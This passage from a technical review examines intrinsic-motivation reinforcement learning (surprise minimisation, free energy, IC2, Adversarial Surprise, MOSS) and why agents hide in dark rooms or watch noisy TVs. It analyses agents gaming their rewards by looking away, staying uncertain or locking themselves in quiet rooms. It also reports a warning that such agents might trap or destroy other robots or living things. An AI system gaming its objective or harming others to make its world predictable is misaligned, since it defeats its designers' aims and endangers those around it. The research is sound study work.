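| Watch pictures that are pure noise | 4.15 | 0 | 4.15 |

Information gain leads the agent to leave the dark room and look at the poster. Once it has nothing left to learn, it returns, because the preferred density still favours darkness over any single picture. Keeping it out would require different preferences or a continuing supply of things to learn.

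The information term is zero if the agent is certain of the hidden state, or if every possible hidden state would produce the observation with the same probability. The agent calculates the term from its own beliefs, so the term can also be zero when the agent is confidently wrong. If the agent is certain that the lit room has a poster of a tree, it expects to learn nothing by looking, even if the poster shows a boat.

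Whether noise contributes information depends on what the model includes in the hidden state. In the last row of the table, a screen shows a random picture at each step, which the model treats as noise. If the model instead includes the current picture in the hidden state, every look gives 4 bits of information. The expected free energy is then 0.15 at every step, and the agent keeps watching what is effectively a noisy TV. The same happens if the agent observes the hidden state exactly, because the information gain then equals the entropy of the state it expects to enter.

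*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* describes this entropy as a drive to explore. In the paper, the value of a sequence of actions is the entropy of the outcomes plus their expected utility, where utility is the logarithm of the preferred probability. If the agent prefers light and dark equally, choosing either room has a value of −1 bit, while letting a fair coin choose has a value of 0. The agent therefore favours the coin toss, although it already knows the odds and learns nothing about how the world works.

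*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) includes a further term that rewards learning the world's rules. The term is the information an agent expects to gain about how its actions change the state and how each state produces observations. For the fair coin, it falls to zero once the agent is certain of the coin's odds. In a finite world with fixed rules, it eventually fades everywhere the agent keeps visiting. Where the agent goes then depends on its preferences and any remaining uncertainty about the state.

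Seth and colleagues say that the terms rewarding information follow from the mathematics of planning ahead and don't have to be added separately. Sun and Firestone object that this account doesn't specify how far ahead people plan, which could be a day or a lifetime. How far ahead an agent plans can determine whether it leaves the dark room. If it plans five steps ahead and the poster is ten steps away, it won't take the poster's information into account.

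They also doubt that information explains why people replay a favourite song, or why a terminally ill patient takes a long-awaited trip. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail, and describe the free-energy principle as a framework, "not a testable hypothesis in and of itself". Specific models built within it can still be tested. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* credits expected free energy with solving the dark-room problem, on the grounds that humans don't expect to spend long in the dark. That explanation relies on preferences and doesn't need the information term.

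### Tests on agents

Ovalle and Lucas's Flappy Bird agents fit their own density to a signal chosen by the designer. The signal is 1 while the agent is in the game, so the agent's preference for staying in the game strengthens as it survives longer. If 19 of 20 readings are 1, another 1 has a surprise of 0.07 bits and a 0 has a surprise of 4.32 bits. If 19 of the readings had been 0, the agent would have the opposite preference. The method therefore depends on the game starting the agent in a condition worth preserving, as Ovalle and Lucas acknowledge.

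One agent was trained to minimise surprise without a model of the game, and another to minimise expected free energy by predicting the results of possible action sequences. The second agent's average survival over ten random starts improved with training. But unlike the first agent, it both planned ahead and sought information, so comparing the two can't show how much the information term contributed. The game also penalises inactivity, which makes it a poor test of whether an agent would leave a safe, quiet place.

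Torresan and colleagues gave four agents different fixed preferences in a grid world where each had to reach a goal. The goals were "hard" or "soft", depending on how strongly the agent preferred them, and the agents either had intermediate goals along the way or did not. Agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their actions changed the world.

A stronger preference makes an agent less likely to explore, because the expected information has to outweigh the preference. If the preferred probabilities are 0.9 for a familiar place and 0.1 for an unfamiliar one, going to the unfamiliar place adds 3.17 bits of surprise, so 1 bit of expected information isn't enough to make the agent go. With 0.6 and 0.4, the increase is only 0.58 bits, and the agent goes. Intermediate goals may have reduced learning in a similar way, by giving the agents a reason to stay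 on the route to the goal. The experiment supports using fixed preferences to direct an agent, but it didn't include a dark room, and the paper focuses on worlds where the agent observes the state directly.

### Preferences about what the agent can't see

A fixed preference over observations gives an agent no reason to care about anything that never affects its observations. Defenders of the free-energy principle have argued that keeping sensations predictable also keeps the world predictable, because the entropy of the sensations limits the entropy of the hidden states. Rhinehart and colleagues object that the proof assumes a diffeomorphism between states and observations, a smooth one-to-one mapping with a smooth inverse. An agent with a limited view doesn't meet this condition, because different states can give it the same observation.

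When there are finitely many states and observations, a one-to-one mapping between them makes their entropies equal. In a block MDP, noise only adds to the observation entropy, which therefore remains an upper limit on the state entropy. Aliasing breaks this limit. In the two-room world, suppose each of the two particles is equally likely to be in any of ten cells, independently of the other. Their positions have an entropy of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, but an agent in the empty room sees the same picture at every step, so its observation entropy is zero.

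A fixed preference may not keep an agent out of the dark room, depending on whether it concerns the presence or the absence of something. If the designer makes moving particles unlikely under the preferred density, the agent can satisfy the preference by staying in an empty room. If the designer instead makes a stopped particle likely and an empty view unlikely, the agent has to find a particle and stop it. Even then, it could stay beside that particle while the other particle kept moving out of sight, unless its reward also depended on its beliefs about what it couldn't see.

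## Does modelling the hidden state stop an agent from hiding?

An agent in the empty room sees the same picture at every step, but it may still know that two particles are moving next door. If its reward depended on how well it knew their positions, looking away would reduce its reward. Rhinehart and colleagues built an agent on this idea, using a method they called IC2 (Intrinsic Control via Information Capture). It found and stopped most of the particles in the two-room world. But agents with the same kind of model and slightly different rewards still hid.

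### Uncertainty about what is out of sight

Suppose a particle moves one cell left or right at random at each step. An agent that watches it always knows where it is. If the agent looks away at a blank wall, the entropy of its view is zero, but the entropy of its belief about the particle's position grows. After one step the particle could be in either of two cells, so the belief has an entropy of 1 bit. This rises to 1.5 bits after two steps and about 2 bits after four. If the agent stops the particle before leaving, the entropy of its belief also stays at zero, whichever room the agent goes to.

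Rhinehart and colleagues compare three aims for an agent that lives outdoors near a goat. If the aim is to make its next observation predictable, the agent avoids the goat. If the aim is to be certain about the hidden state, it finds the goat and keeps watching it. If the aim is also to keep the hidden state the same, it builds a fence. IC2 pursues the third aim, which its designers expected to produce more complex behaviour than the other two.

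### How the agent forms its beliefs

Nobody tells the agent which objects exist or how they move. It learns a latent state-space model, which invents its own description of the hidden state. In IC2 the description consists of 16 variables with 16 possible values each. At every step the model does three things:

1. It predicts the next latent state from the current one and the agent's action.
2. It corrects the prediction using the new picture.
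3. It tries to reconstruct the picture from the corrected state.

Training favours accurate reconstructions and small corrections. The model also has a memory, so it can keep predicting a particle's position after the particle leaves view. The corrected prediction is the agent's belief, which the program represents as a weighted mixture built from five sampled guesses.

The agent records the unweighted average of all the beliefs it has held so far in the episode. If it spent half the steps certain that a particle was in one cell and the other half certain that the particle was in another, the record gives each cell a probability of one half. The policy receives the current belief but not this record. SMiRL's policy does receive the parameters of its density model, so its input better indicates which states are currently familiar.

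IC2 uses a novelty-seeking exploration policy to find out what the world contains and a separate control policy to make it predictable. The exploration policy's reward is the disagreement among seven versions of the model's prediction step. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) classes this disagreement as a way to estimate information gain instead of prediction error. In each round, each policy collects 20 episodes. The model learns from all 40, but the control policy learns only from its own.

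### Four rewards from one model

Rhinehart and colleagues used the same model to calculate four rewards for the control policy. Here, q is the current belief and q̄ is the record.

- Certainty is −H(q), the negative entropy of the belief.
- State information gain is the KL divergence from the corrected belief to the model's prediction, which shows how much the new picture taught the agent.
- Niche creation is Σ q log q̄, which is high when the agent believes in states it has believed in before. It is SMiRL's reward applied to beliefs instead of observations.
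- The IC2 reward is −KL(q‖q̄), the negative divergence from the current belief to the record.

Suppose the world has one particle and eight cells. Unless the agent stops it, the particle jumps to a random cell at every step, except in one case, where it moves through the cells in a fixed order. The table gives the reward, in bits per step, for an agent that has a perfect model and has behaved the same way for a long time.

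| Behaviour | Certainty | Information gain | Niche creation | IC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the particle in a known cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Watch it jump at random | 0 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Watch it move in a fixed order | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Look away while it jumps | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

A certainty agent has a reason to track the particle but not to stop it. An information-gain agent does best by watching the random jumps, as it would with a noisy TV, and stopping them would end its supply of information. Niche creation favours stopping the particle over everything else. It penalises even perfectly predictable movement, because the record then covers all eight cells.

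IC2 gives its highest reward for stopping the particle and also for looking away. This tie comes from the way IC2 treats uncertainty.

### What the entropy bonus changes

The divergence can be split in two, which shows that IC2 is niche creation with a bonus for belief entropy:

−KL(q‖q̄) = Σ q log q̄ + H(q)

Under the IC2 reward, an agent that knows where the particle is loses reward by losing track of it, even though the reward includes a bonus for uncertainty. The total reward is a KL divergence with its sign flipped. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the reward can't rise above zero, and it reaches zero only if the belief matches the record. Suppose the record gives one cell a probability of 93% and each of the other seven cells 1%. An agent that becomes completely uncertain gains a bonus of 3 bits, but its niche creation reward falls to −5.83 bits, for a total of −2.83. If it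 stays certain of the most likely cell, its total is −0.10.

The bonus cancels the penalty for being uncertain all the time. When beliefs are scored against the finished record, niche creation averages −H(q̄) over an episode, and maximising this minimises variation in the states the agent believes in. IC2 adds the average entropy of the individual beliefs, so it penalises changes in belief rather than uncertainty itself. An agent that has never had any idea where the particle is, and never looks, has an unchanging belief and earns the maximum.

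Rhinehart and colleagues added the bonus to encourage exploration, so that the agent might find a broader set of states it can keep stable. In practice, hiding may not earn the full reward, because a belief built from five guesses could shift from step to step while an object is out of sight, and each shift would count as a change.

### Results in four environments

The researchers tested the rewards in both sizes of the two-room world. In the large one, which has five particles, the agent sees a five-by-five block of cells. They also used DefendTheCenter, a Doom scenario in which the agent stands in the middle of a circular arena and can only turn or shoot as monsters approach. In a third task, a box bounces around a large 3D room. The agent can freeze the box when close to it, or pin it against a wall.

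After five million steps of training, they ran each method for 150 episodes, 50 for each of its three random starts.

For comparison, the table includes a random policy and an "oracle" with privileged information, such as the particles' true positions. It also includes empowerment, a reward for how much the agent's actions can influence its later observations. "Locked" is the average share of particles stopped, and "seen" is the average share of objects in view.

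| Reward | Small rooms: locked | Large rooms: locked | Large rooms: seen | Box: captured | Box: seen | Doom: kills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 58% | 46% | 73% | 67% | 28.2 |
| Niche creation + information gain | 92% | 67% | 50% | 84% | 88% | 0.0 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 0% | 0% | 39% | 1% | 10.0 |
| Certainty | 6% | 0% | 0% | 29% | 16% | 7.2 |
| Information gain | 0% | 26% | 23% | 57% | 54% | 0.2 |
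| SMiRL on observations | 25% | 11% | 9% | 46% | 20% | 7.6 |
| Empowerment | 0% | 0% | 0% | 49% | 22% | 16.2 |
| Random policy | 61% | 27% | 14% | 54% | 16% | 14.2 |
| Oracle | 98% | 89% | 46% | 95% | 96% | 28.0 |

IC2 is the only learned reward that clearly beat the random policy in all four environments. In Doom it matched an oracle trained on the game's own score. The random policy scored 61% in the small rooms, where it is easy to stop particles by accident, so the large rooms are a better test. In the large rooms, IC2 locked about twice as many particles as the random policy, but the world didn't become much more orderly. The entropy of the particles' positions over the episode was 3.13, compared with 3.32 when agents locked nothing and 1.02 for the oracle. This may be because the particles visited many cells before the agent reached them.

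SMiRL's agents, which modelled the observations directly, locked fewer particles than the random policy in both sizes of the two-room world. In the large rooms, they also saw fewer particles. Elsewhere, including the small rooms, they had objects in view about as often as the random policy did, so the small-room numbers alone don't show that they hid. Rhinehart and colleagues relied partly on watching the agents to conclude that they hid.

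The paper describes information-gain agents as watching without interfering. This fits their behaviour in the small rooms, where they saw 55% of the particles and locked none, and in Doom, where they kept a nearby monster in the middle of the picture and almost never shot. It fits less well in the other two environments, where their rates of locking and capture were close to the random policy's. In the box task, an agent can capture the box and still learn from it, because a box that is pinned against a wall but not frozen bounces rapidly back and forth in full view.

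Rewarding the agent for information gain as well as niche creation produced this pinning behaviour and the best results in the large rooms and the box task. In Doom, the agent trained with this combined reward killed no monsters. According to the paper's summary, it did shoot them, but according to the detailed discussion, it behaved much like the information-gain agent, probably because information gain dominated the combined reward.

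The empowerment agents never locked a particle in either version of the two-room world, possibly because tagging a particle is permanent and so uses up a way of influencing later observations. Similarly, Viteri and colleagues prove that in their alarm world, an agent that maximises its long-run average empowerment never inspects the machine, because inspection turns off a display that the agent could otherwise control.

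### Agents that tracked the world and still looked away

Modelling the hidden state was not enough to stop agents from looking away. Niche creation is the most direct version of the stated aim, yet its agents never saw a particle in the large rooms and had the box in view only 1% of the time in the box task. In Doom, they shot the monsters visible at the start, then turned left and right over the part of the arena they had just cleared. They had no action for standing still, so this was the closest they could get to staring at an empty wall.

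With a perfect model, certainty agents should at least have kept the particles in view, but they saw only 1% of them in the small rooms and none in the large ones. The learned model may have been too confident about what it couldn't see. If each of five particles could be in any of 100 cells, an accurate belief would have about 33 bits of entropy. A belief made from five confident guesses would have at most 2.3 bits, so the penalty for looking away would be much too small. This explanation is speculative, because Rhinehart and colleagues didn't compare the model's uncertainty with the true uncertainty.

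The difference between niche creation and IC2 is harder to explain. With perfect beliefs, niche creation gives agents a stronger incentive to search for the particles than IC2 does, yet it was the IC2 agents that searched. The two rewards differ only by the entropy bonus. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the bonus made agents explore more. If so, it changed what the agents discovered during training more than it changed which behaviour was best.

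Plots of the rewards during the box task support the idea that the strategy was hard to discover. Both niche creation and IC2 rewards fell as the agent approached the box to pin it, and recovered only once the box was trapped. Trapping the box therefore increases total reward only if enough of the episode remains to make up for the drop. As in SMiRL's HauntedHouse, an agent that gives up early never learns that the later calm outweighs the initial disturbance. With three random starts, luck could also account for part of the gap.

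### What IC2 depends on

An object missing from the latent state has no effect on any of these rewards. If the model doesn't represent the particles, the agent has no reason to look for them and can sit still with a clear and stable belief. The model learns about objects only if they appear in the training data, and the exploration policy is meant to ensure that they do. Rhinehart and colleagues say that random exploration may sometimes be enough, but a practical method needs a deliberate strategy. They report no runs without the exploration policy, so its contribution to the results is unknown.

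The exploration policy can also fail, because random images can trap agents that seek disagreement between models. Long gaps between sightings are another difficulty. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) notes that methods based on surprise in a learned latent space struggle when the state depends on a long history. Even a good model would have trouble retaining information about a particle that was visible for two steps and then out of view for 90.

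The record covers only one episode. Extending it over several is possible, but it takes more computation, because the program stores every belief.

Success could also be harmful. The researchers warn that if several robots used niche-based rewards in the same place, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others, because other robots are a source of uncertainty. An agent released among living things without safeguards might trap or destroy them to make them easier to predict, unless it expected cooperation to reduce its uncertainty more.

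### Exploring with beliefs

Beliefs can also help a novelty-seeking agent, which has the opposite problem with partial observations. It can get varied observations without visiting many hidden states, as the rescue robot does when it only turns its camera. *How to Explore with Belief*, by Zamboni and colleagues, proposes maximising the entropy of "believed states" instead, so that the agent visits as many hidden states as possible.

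At each step, the agent draws one state at random from its belief. Its score is the entropy of the list of states it has drawn by the end of the episode, which are states it may have visited. Storing separate action probabilities for every possible history would take far too much memory, so the agent uses a simpler policy that stores them for each hidden state and averages them, weighted by the belief. If the agent is 80% sure it is in a state where it should go left and 20% sure it is in one where it should go right, it goes left 80% of the time.

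This score solves one problem that the same group's ambiguity penalty on observations did not solve. In the world of three quiet rooms and one noisy room, an agent that stays in the noisy room always knows which room it is in, so its believed states are all the same and their entropy is zero, however varied the pictures are. The agent has to move between rooms to score well. As with expected free energy, this works only if the model treats the pictures as noise rather than as part of the hidden state.

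The agent can now raise its score by staying uncertain, a problem Zamboni and colleagues call hallucination. For example, an agent might be in one of ten identical rooms in a row, with no idea which one. If it stands still for 100 steps, the states it draws are spread over all ten rooms, and their entropy averages about 3.3 bits. It has explored nothing, but it scores almost the same as an agent that knows its position and walks evenly through all the rooms.

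Zamboni and colleagues measure the danger by the hallucination probability p, the chance that the believed states have higher entropy than the true ones. If there are S possible states, then for a given path

true entropy ≥ (believed entropy − p log₂ S) ÷ (1 − p)

With 36 states, a believed entropy of 4 bits guarantees a true entropy of at least 3.98 bits if the hallucination probability p is 0.02, but only 2.83 bits if p is 0.5, and it guarantees nothing if p is 0.9. The paper's definition of p also counts cases where the believed and true entropies are equal, so an agent that always knows its exact position would have a p of 1. Counting only the cases where the believed entropy is strictly higher avoids this, and the bound still holds. The agent can't calculate p because that requires the true states.

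Their remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the total entropy of the beliefs:

score = entropy of believed states − ρ × Σ H(b)

Here b is the belief at each step and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. With ρ = 0.01, the agent that stands still in the ten rooms loses 3.3 bits, which reduces its score to zero. It can do better by walking left nine times, which guarantees that it is in the leftmost room, whatever the pictures look like. From there it can visit every room in the row and always know where it is.

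A penalty that is too strong could itself make the agent settle in a predictable state. Suppose the agent's movements sometimes fail, so that its beliefs have an average entropy of 1 bit while it tours the rooms. Over 100 steps, its score is about 3.3 − 100ρ. An agent that stays at the end wall and knows it is there scores about zero, so staying there is better if ρ is above 0.033. Methods that subtract too much for noise over-correct in a similar way.

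### Tests of the penalty

Zamboni and colleagues tested the method in grids of 25 or 36 cells, with 16 runs for each setting. In some grids, the agent received a blurred reading of its position. In others, it observed only which of four rooms it was in, or only whether it was on the left or right side. They judged every method by the entropy of the true states.

When observations were accurate and movements never failed, maximising observation entropy worked as well as any other objective. As observations got worse, its performance fell, while maximising believed entropy held up much better. Adding the penalty always helped, either by speeding up training or by improving the final result. The benefit was clear when one movement in ten failed, which made it harder for the agent to keep track of its position. Without the penalty, the agent's beliefs were then very uncertain, consistent with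 the hallucination argument. With the penalty, uncertainty fell and true exploration improved, so the agent did not retreat to a corner.

In one grid with very uninformative observations, the penalised agent did slightly better than an agent trained on the true state entropy. No policy can beat the best one for the true objective, so the advantage must come from the training process.

These first tests used exact beliefs, which require complete knowledge of the world's rules. Zamboni and colleagues then added random errors to the beliefs. Small errors made little difference, and the penalised version was less affected by larger ones. But independent random errors are a mild test. A learned model that doesn't represent an object makes the same mistake at every step, and a penalty on uncertainty won't reveal that mistake.

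### What later agents do with their beliefs

*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) describes a failure much like hallucination in agents that learn their own latent states. The researchers trained Dreamer agents, which learn a world model, with several intrinsic rewards. The agents with a novelty reward had the least varied observations and actions. Their models kept changing in a few dimensions during training, so familiar situations looked new and earned the reward without real exploration. A belief penalty wouldn't necessarily help, because an agent can be certain of a latent state whose description keeps changing.

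Reducing uncertainty works well when the agent only has to uncover a map. In *Combining Deep Architectures for Information Gain estimation and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a neural network keeps a belief about each cell of a hidden grid. An agent that always chose the largest immediate drop in entropy explored well without a trained policy, and nearly as well in larger grids. The agent doesn't have to control anything in this task, so the difference between watching a moving object and stopping it doesn't arise.

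*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) comes closer to testing whether good beliefs prevent settling. Its agents live in a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Food appears and disappears at random, and an agent can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it. Agents use energy whether they move or stay still, and one that runs out can no longer act. The researchers computed the policies from a known model of the world and careful belief updates, so a poor model or unlucky training can't explain differences between the agents.

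One agent maximised the randomness of its own future actions. It looked for food because an agent without energy has only one action left, and when it had enough energy it moved between the two food sources. The other two agents, one using active inference (the free-energy approach to choosing actions) and the other using empowerment, mostly stayed around a single source, even though they tracked the hidden food just as well.

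The active inference objective helps explain this because it penalises ambiguity, the emission entropy of the places the agent expects to visit. Away from the food, both sensors give random readings, which adds 2 bits of ambiguity per step. At either food source, one sensor becomes exact, so each step adds only 1 bit, however much the agent already knows. A trip to the other source takes eight moves, seven of which end in places without a reliable reading, so it adds 7 more bits than staying put. The energy from the food and the information about it give the agent further reasons to stay nearby.

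Knowing the state exactly doesn't guarantee useful exploration either. Viteri and colleagues give an example with three fully visible states, in which one action would reveal an unknown rule of the world. Every policy that maximises the entropy of the visited states instead goes to a random, uninformative state and stays there. They also prove a result for rewards based on the agent's beliefs about the rules. If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each some probability, a policy that explores strictly better always gains more information in total, provided later gains aren't discounted. The true world must be among those the agent considers, so the result doesn't cover an agent whose model leaves out the particles in the next room.

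## Can one agent be driven both to explore and to make its world predictable?

An agent rewarded for predictability can stay in a quiet place even when its beliefs are accurate, and a reward for novelty can keep an agent watching noise. Several groups have therefore tried to combine the two rewards in one agent. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that adding the rewards doesn't work, because a weighted sum of surprise and its negative still rewards only one of the two. Three parts surprise minus one part surprise, for example, is two parts surprise. A designer has to separate the rewards, for instance by giving them to different policies or using them in different episodes.

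### Two policies that share one body

Adversarial Surprise, Fickinger and colleagues' training game, gives one agent two policies that take turns choosing its actions. On its turns, the Control policy receives a familiarity reward, log p(o), much as a SMiRL agent does. The Explore policy receives the negative of Control's total reward on the next turn.

Explore therefore gets no reward for surprising observations on its own turn. It is rewarded only for leaving the agent somewhere that Control can't quickly escape or make predictable. This should make a noisy TV less attractive to Explore. Once Control has learned to switch off the lights in one room, Explore has to find another room to make Control's turn surprising.

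Only the second half of Control's turn counts towards either reward. The unscored first half gives Control time to do something surprising, such as walking past flashing lights to reach a switch.

One of the gridworlds has a dark room and a room with flashing lights, with a door between them. The agent starts among the lights with the door open, and the door's position changes from one episode to the next. An episode lasts 96 steps:

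1. Control acts for 32 steps. It looks for the door and walks into the dark room. If it arrives within 16 steps, all its scored observations are quiet.
2. Explore acts for 32 steps. It walks back among the lights to the point farthest from the door.
3. Control acts for the last 32 steps and heads for the dark room again. If the walk takes 22 steps, about six of the 16 scored observations still show the lights.

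The agent learned this in stages. At first it wandered at random. Then Control learned to reach the dark room, and Explore learned to take the agent back out. Finally, Control learned to lock the door during its first turn, which left Explore less time to get back to the lights.

Fickinger and colleagues present these stages as evidence that competition leads to increasingly complex skills. Locking the door is a harder skill than finding the dark room, and it only helps Control a turn later. But it is also a more effective way of staying in the dark room. Control learned from the competition to secure its hiding place, but it still had an incentive to hide.

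### What the coverage theorem guarantees

Fickinger and colleagues also prove a theorem about exploration in block MDPs, where each observation identifies the state that produced it. Under certain conditions, the game makes the agent visit at least one state within T steps of every state, where T is the length of Control's turn. The distance between two states is the fewest steps in which some policy can get from one to the other with certainty, in whichever direction takes longer.

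The proof uses the split of observation entropy into visitation entropy and average emission entropy. If Control can always end its turn in a dark room, the emission entropy there is the same whatever Explore did beforehand. Explore can then raise only the visitation entropy, so it should spread the agent's visits over many places.

In the main text, every state must have a dark room at a distance of exactly T. The appendix relaxes this to a distance of T or less, as long as the agent can still arrive in exactly T steps, for example by walking there and waiting.

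Suppose T is 16 and a corridor has 33 cells, with a dark room in the middle cell and a different set of flickering images in each of the others. The corridor meets the appendix's condition, since the agent can reach the middle from any cell and wait there. Only the two end cells meet the main text's condition. The dark room fails it because its distance from the nearest dark room is zero. The appendix's version is probably the intended one, since it matches the main text's explanation of its condition.

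The theorem also guarantees little in the corridor. Every cell is within 16 steps of the middle, so an agent that never leaves the dark room satisfies the conclusion. Staying there is also a solution of the game. Control can bring the agent back to the dark room from wherever Explore takes it, so Explore earns as much by standing still as by touring the corridor. Fickinger and colleagues write in their background section that the algorithm fully covers the hidden states of a large family of block MDPs, a much stronger claim than the theorem supports.

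The theorem is more useful in a large world with scattered dark rooms. Suppose the corridor has 330 cells, with a dark room in the middle of each 33-cell stretch. Each cell is within 16 steps of at most 33 cells, so the agent has to visit at least ten cells spread along the corridor.

The proof assumes Explore can choose which dark rooms the agent ends up in, but Control makes the last T moves. If Control can reach either of two dark rooms from any state, it gets the lowest entropy by always returning to the same one, and the agent may never see the other. The theorem also assumes Explore can start Control's turn from any state. In a real episode, Explore has to begin where Control left the agent, which may be behind a locked door.

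With turns of 32 steps, the trained version of the game has the same weakness in the 33-cell corridor, because Control can reach the dark room before its scored steps begin. Whether Explore then has any reason to move depends on which observations enter the density model. In the paper's pseudocode, every observation enters the model, so Explore could make the dark room less familiar by wandering among the flickering cells first. But according to the appendix, only the scored observations from Control's turns enter it, in which case Explore's wandering would not affect either reward.

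### How well the game explored in practice

In the four-room worlds where flashing lights seemed to distract RND agents, the Adversarial Surprise agent visited every room during training. It also visited more rooms per episode than the alternatives. SMiRL agents stayed in the dark rooms or turned to face a wall.

Fickinger and colleagues counted the rooms visited during both policies' turns, so an agent could score well even if it spent all of Control's turns in the dark. The test is good evidence that Explore keeps moving the agent, but it doesn't measure how much time the agent spends in quiet places. These worlds also don't fully meet the theorem's conditions, because different spots in an empty room can look the same to the agent.

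Fickinger and colleagues plotted the positions each agent reached in the Doom scenario TakeCover during the first 1,000 training steps. The Adversarial Surprise agent covered the full width of the map. The RND agent missed both edges, and the SMiRL agent missed the right one. These plots show how the agents begin to explore, but not where they settle after training.

The researchers then measured the game scores of agents that had trained without using those scores. Adversarial Surprise did best in Doom and in three of the four Atari games, and SMiRL did best in the fourth, Freeway. Fickinger and colleagues explain that SMiRL's agents did badly in the other games because they hid from enemies. RND's scores often fell during training as its bonus shrank.

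As in the four-room tests, the plots for Atari and Doom show only the best three of six runs, although the caption for the Atari results mentions five. Leaving out the worst half of the runs hides how often training failed. This matters especially in a game between two policies, where training may be unstable because each policy's learning problem changes whenever the other improves.

Turn length also needs tuning. In a gridworld test, turns of 8 to 16 steps worked best, though the four-room experiments used 32. In Atari and Doom, Explore acted for 64 steps and Control for 128. A designer who doesn't know how far apart the quiet and noisy places are would have to find a suitable length by trial and error.

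### Taking turns on a fixed schedule

Zhao and colleagues replaced the game with a simple schedule. Their method, MOSS (Mixture Of SurpriseS), trains one network to produce many behaviours, or skills, and a list of random numbers determines which skill it uses. The numbers are positive in the first half of each episode, when the agent is rewarded for surprise, and negative in the second half, when the reward changes sign.

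The surprise reward is ln(1 + ρ), where ρ is the average distance from the agent's latest move to similar moves in a sample of its experience. Repeating exactly the same move makes ρ zero, the best possible result in the second half.

Zhao and colleagues tested MOSS on three simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and an arm. Each agent trained for 2 million steps without a task, then for 100,000 steps with a task reward. They also retested Adversarial Surprise, giving each of its two policies 2 million steps. The table shows average scores over four tasks per robot, calculated from the published results. Every method had 12 random starts, all included in the results.

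| Method | Walker | Four-legged robot | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Network Distillation | 554 | 648 | 102 |
| Adversarial Surprise, better policy | 579 | 420 | 141 |
| CIC, which only seeks surprise | 783 | 524 | 145 |
| MOSS | 791 | 676 | 150 |

Adversarial Surprise did much worse than RND on the four-legged robot, slightly better on the walker and better on the arm. This benchmark doesn't suit it, because the robots' surroundings respond predictably and nothing moves on its own, so the Control policy has little to learn except how to keep still.

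MOSS is built on CIC, and nearly all of its advantage over CIC comes from the four-legged robot, where RND did almost as well. The table is therefore weak evidence that learning to lower surprise helped. Zhao and colleagues' test with random disturbances is more convincing. When they added noise to about 30% of the walker's actions, CIC's performance fell, while MOSS's hardly changed.

In two Doom scenarios, MOSS scored 10% and 23% higher than a version that only minimised surprise. The table of Doom results omits CIC, which only seeks surprise, so it doesn't show whether adding surprise minimisation improved on seeking surprise alone.

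The fixed timetable gives the first half of every episode to exploration and the second half to making the world predictable. In a world where nothing changes by itself, the agent earns the most reward in the second half by standing still. This wouldn't show up in the robot tests, because the task reward comes afterwards and can favour the exploring skills. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their timetable doesn't depend on what is happening around the agent. A more elaborate switching rule performed better but needed tuning and extra computation.

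### Choosing the direction that makes more difference

In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe an agent that learns whether raising or lowering surprise suits its world better. The agent does one or the other for a whole episode. A bandit algorithm makes the choice by trying both options repeatedly and gradually favouring the one with better results.

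The feedback after each episode is

feedback = |H − H_random| ÷ H_random

Here H is the entropy of the density model the agent has fitted to the episode, and H_random is the average value of H under a random policy, measured before training. The researchers reason that a random policy has no control over its surroundings, so an entropy far above or below H_random must be a sign of control.

The algorithm scores each direction by its average feedback plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the agent has tried that direction, then picks the direction with the higher score. The policy receives the chosen direction as an input, along with the density model's parameters, so it can learn a separate behaviour for each direction.

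In experiments with five random starts each, the agent usually raised or lowered entropy according to which helped with the task. It raised entropy in the maze and found the exit, and it lowered entropy in Tetris and survived. In the Atari version of Freeway, it crossed the road more often than an agent that only sought surprise. Hugessen and colleagues suggest that it may have learned something from mixing the two goals that it would not have learned from either alone.

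In the butterfly world, whether the agent learned to catch butterflies or avoid them depended on how crowded the map was. On a large map with very few butterflies, a random policy caught hardly any, so catching them changed the entropy a lot. The agent learned to lower entropy and caught almost all of them. With many butterflies, a random policy caught plenty by accident, so avoiding them made the larger difference and the agent learned to do that. At densities in between, it switched back and forth.

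On the small map, the agent also chose to raise entropy, which meant avoiding the butterflies. This doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that the agent earned high task rewards in all the purpose-built environments. The selection rule worked as designed, but raising entropy, the direction in which the agent had more effect, was wrong for the task.

The rule is similar to the relative entropy gap that Berseth and colleagues used to judge whether a world is unstable. If one direction raises entropy above the random level and the other lowers it below that level, the agent prefers to raise entropy when the gap is positive and lower it when the gap is negative. But the agent estimates the gap while it trains, so nobody has to classify the world in advance.

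However, hiding also counts as control under this rule. Suppose a random policy spends equal time in each room of the world with three quiet rooms and one noisy room. The table gives the feedback for the best possible behaviour in each direction, assuming exact entropies and free movement between rooms.

| Images in the noisy room | Random policy's entropy (bits) | Feedback for raising | Feedback for lowering |
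|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no noise) | 2.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.83 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 100 | 3.66 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 4.49 | 1.22 | 1 |

In the first three cases, the agent chooses to lower entropy and settles in a quiet room. Since this entropy can't fall below zero, the feedback for lowering it can't exceed 1, which is what a perfectly quiet room gives. The agent will therefore choose such a room unless it can at least double the random policy's entropy. In this world, that becomes possible at about 250 images. The agent then switches to raising entropy and, with 1,000 images, spends 99.7% of its time in the noisy room.

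The success in the maze therefore depended on the random policy exploring it badly. If a random policy already visits everywhere, as in the first row, exploring cannot raise entropy further, so standing still changes it more.

The algorithm also averages the feedback over all past episodes, including those from before the policy had learned anything. If raising entropy has no effect for 1,000 episodes and gets feedback of 0.8 for the next 1,000, its average is only 0.4. An easy hiding place that got 0.5 from the start would still have a higher average.

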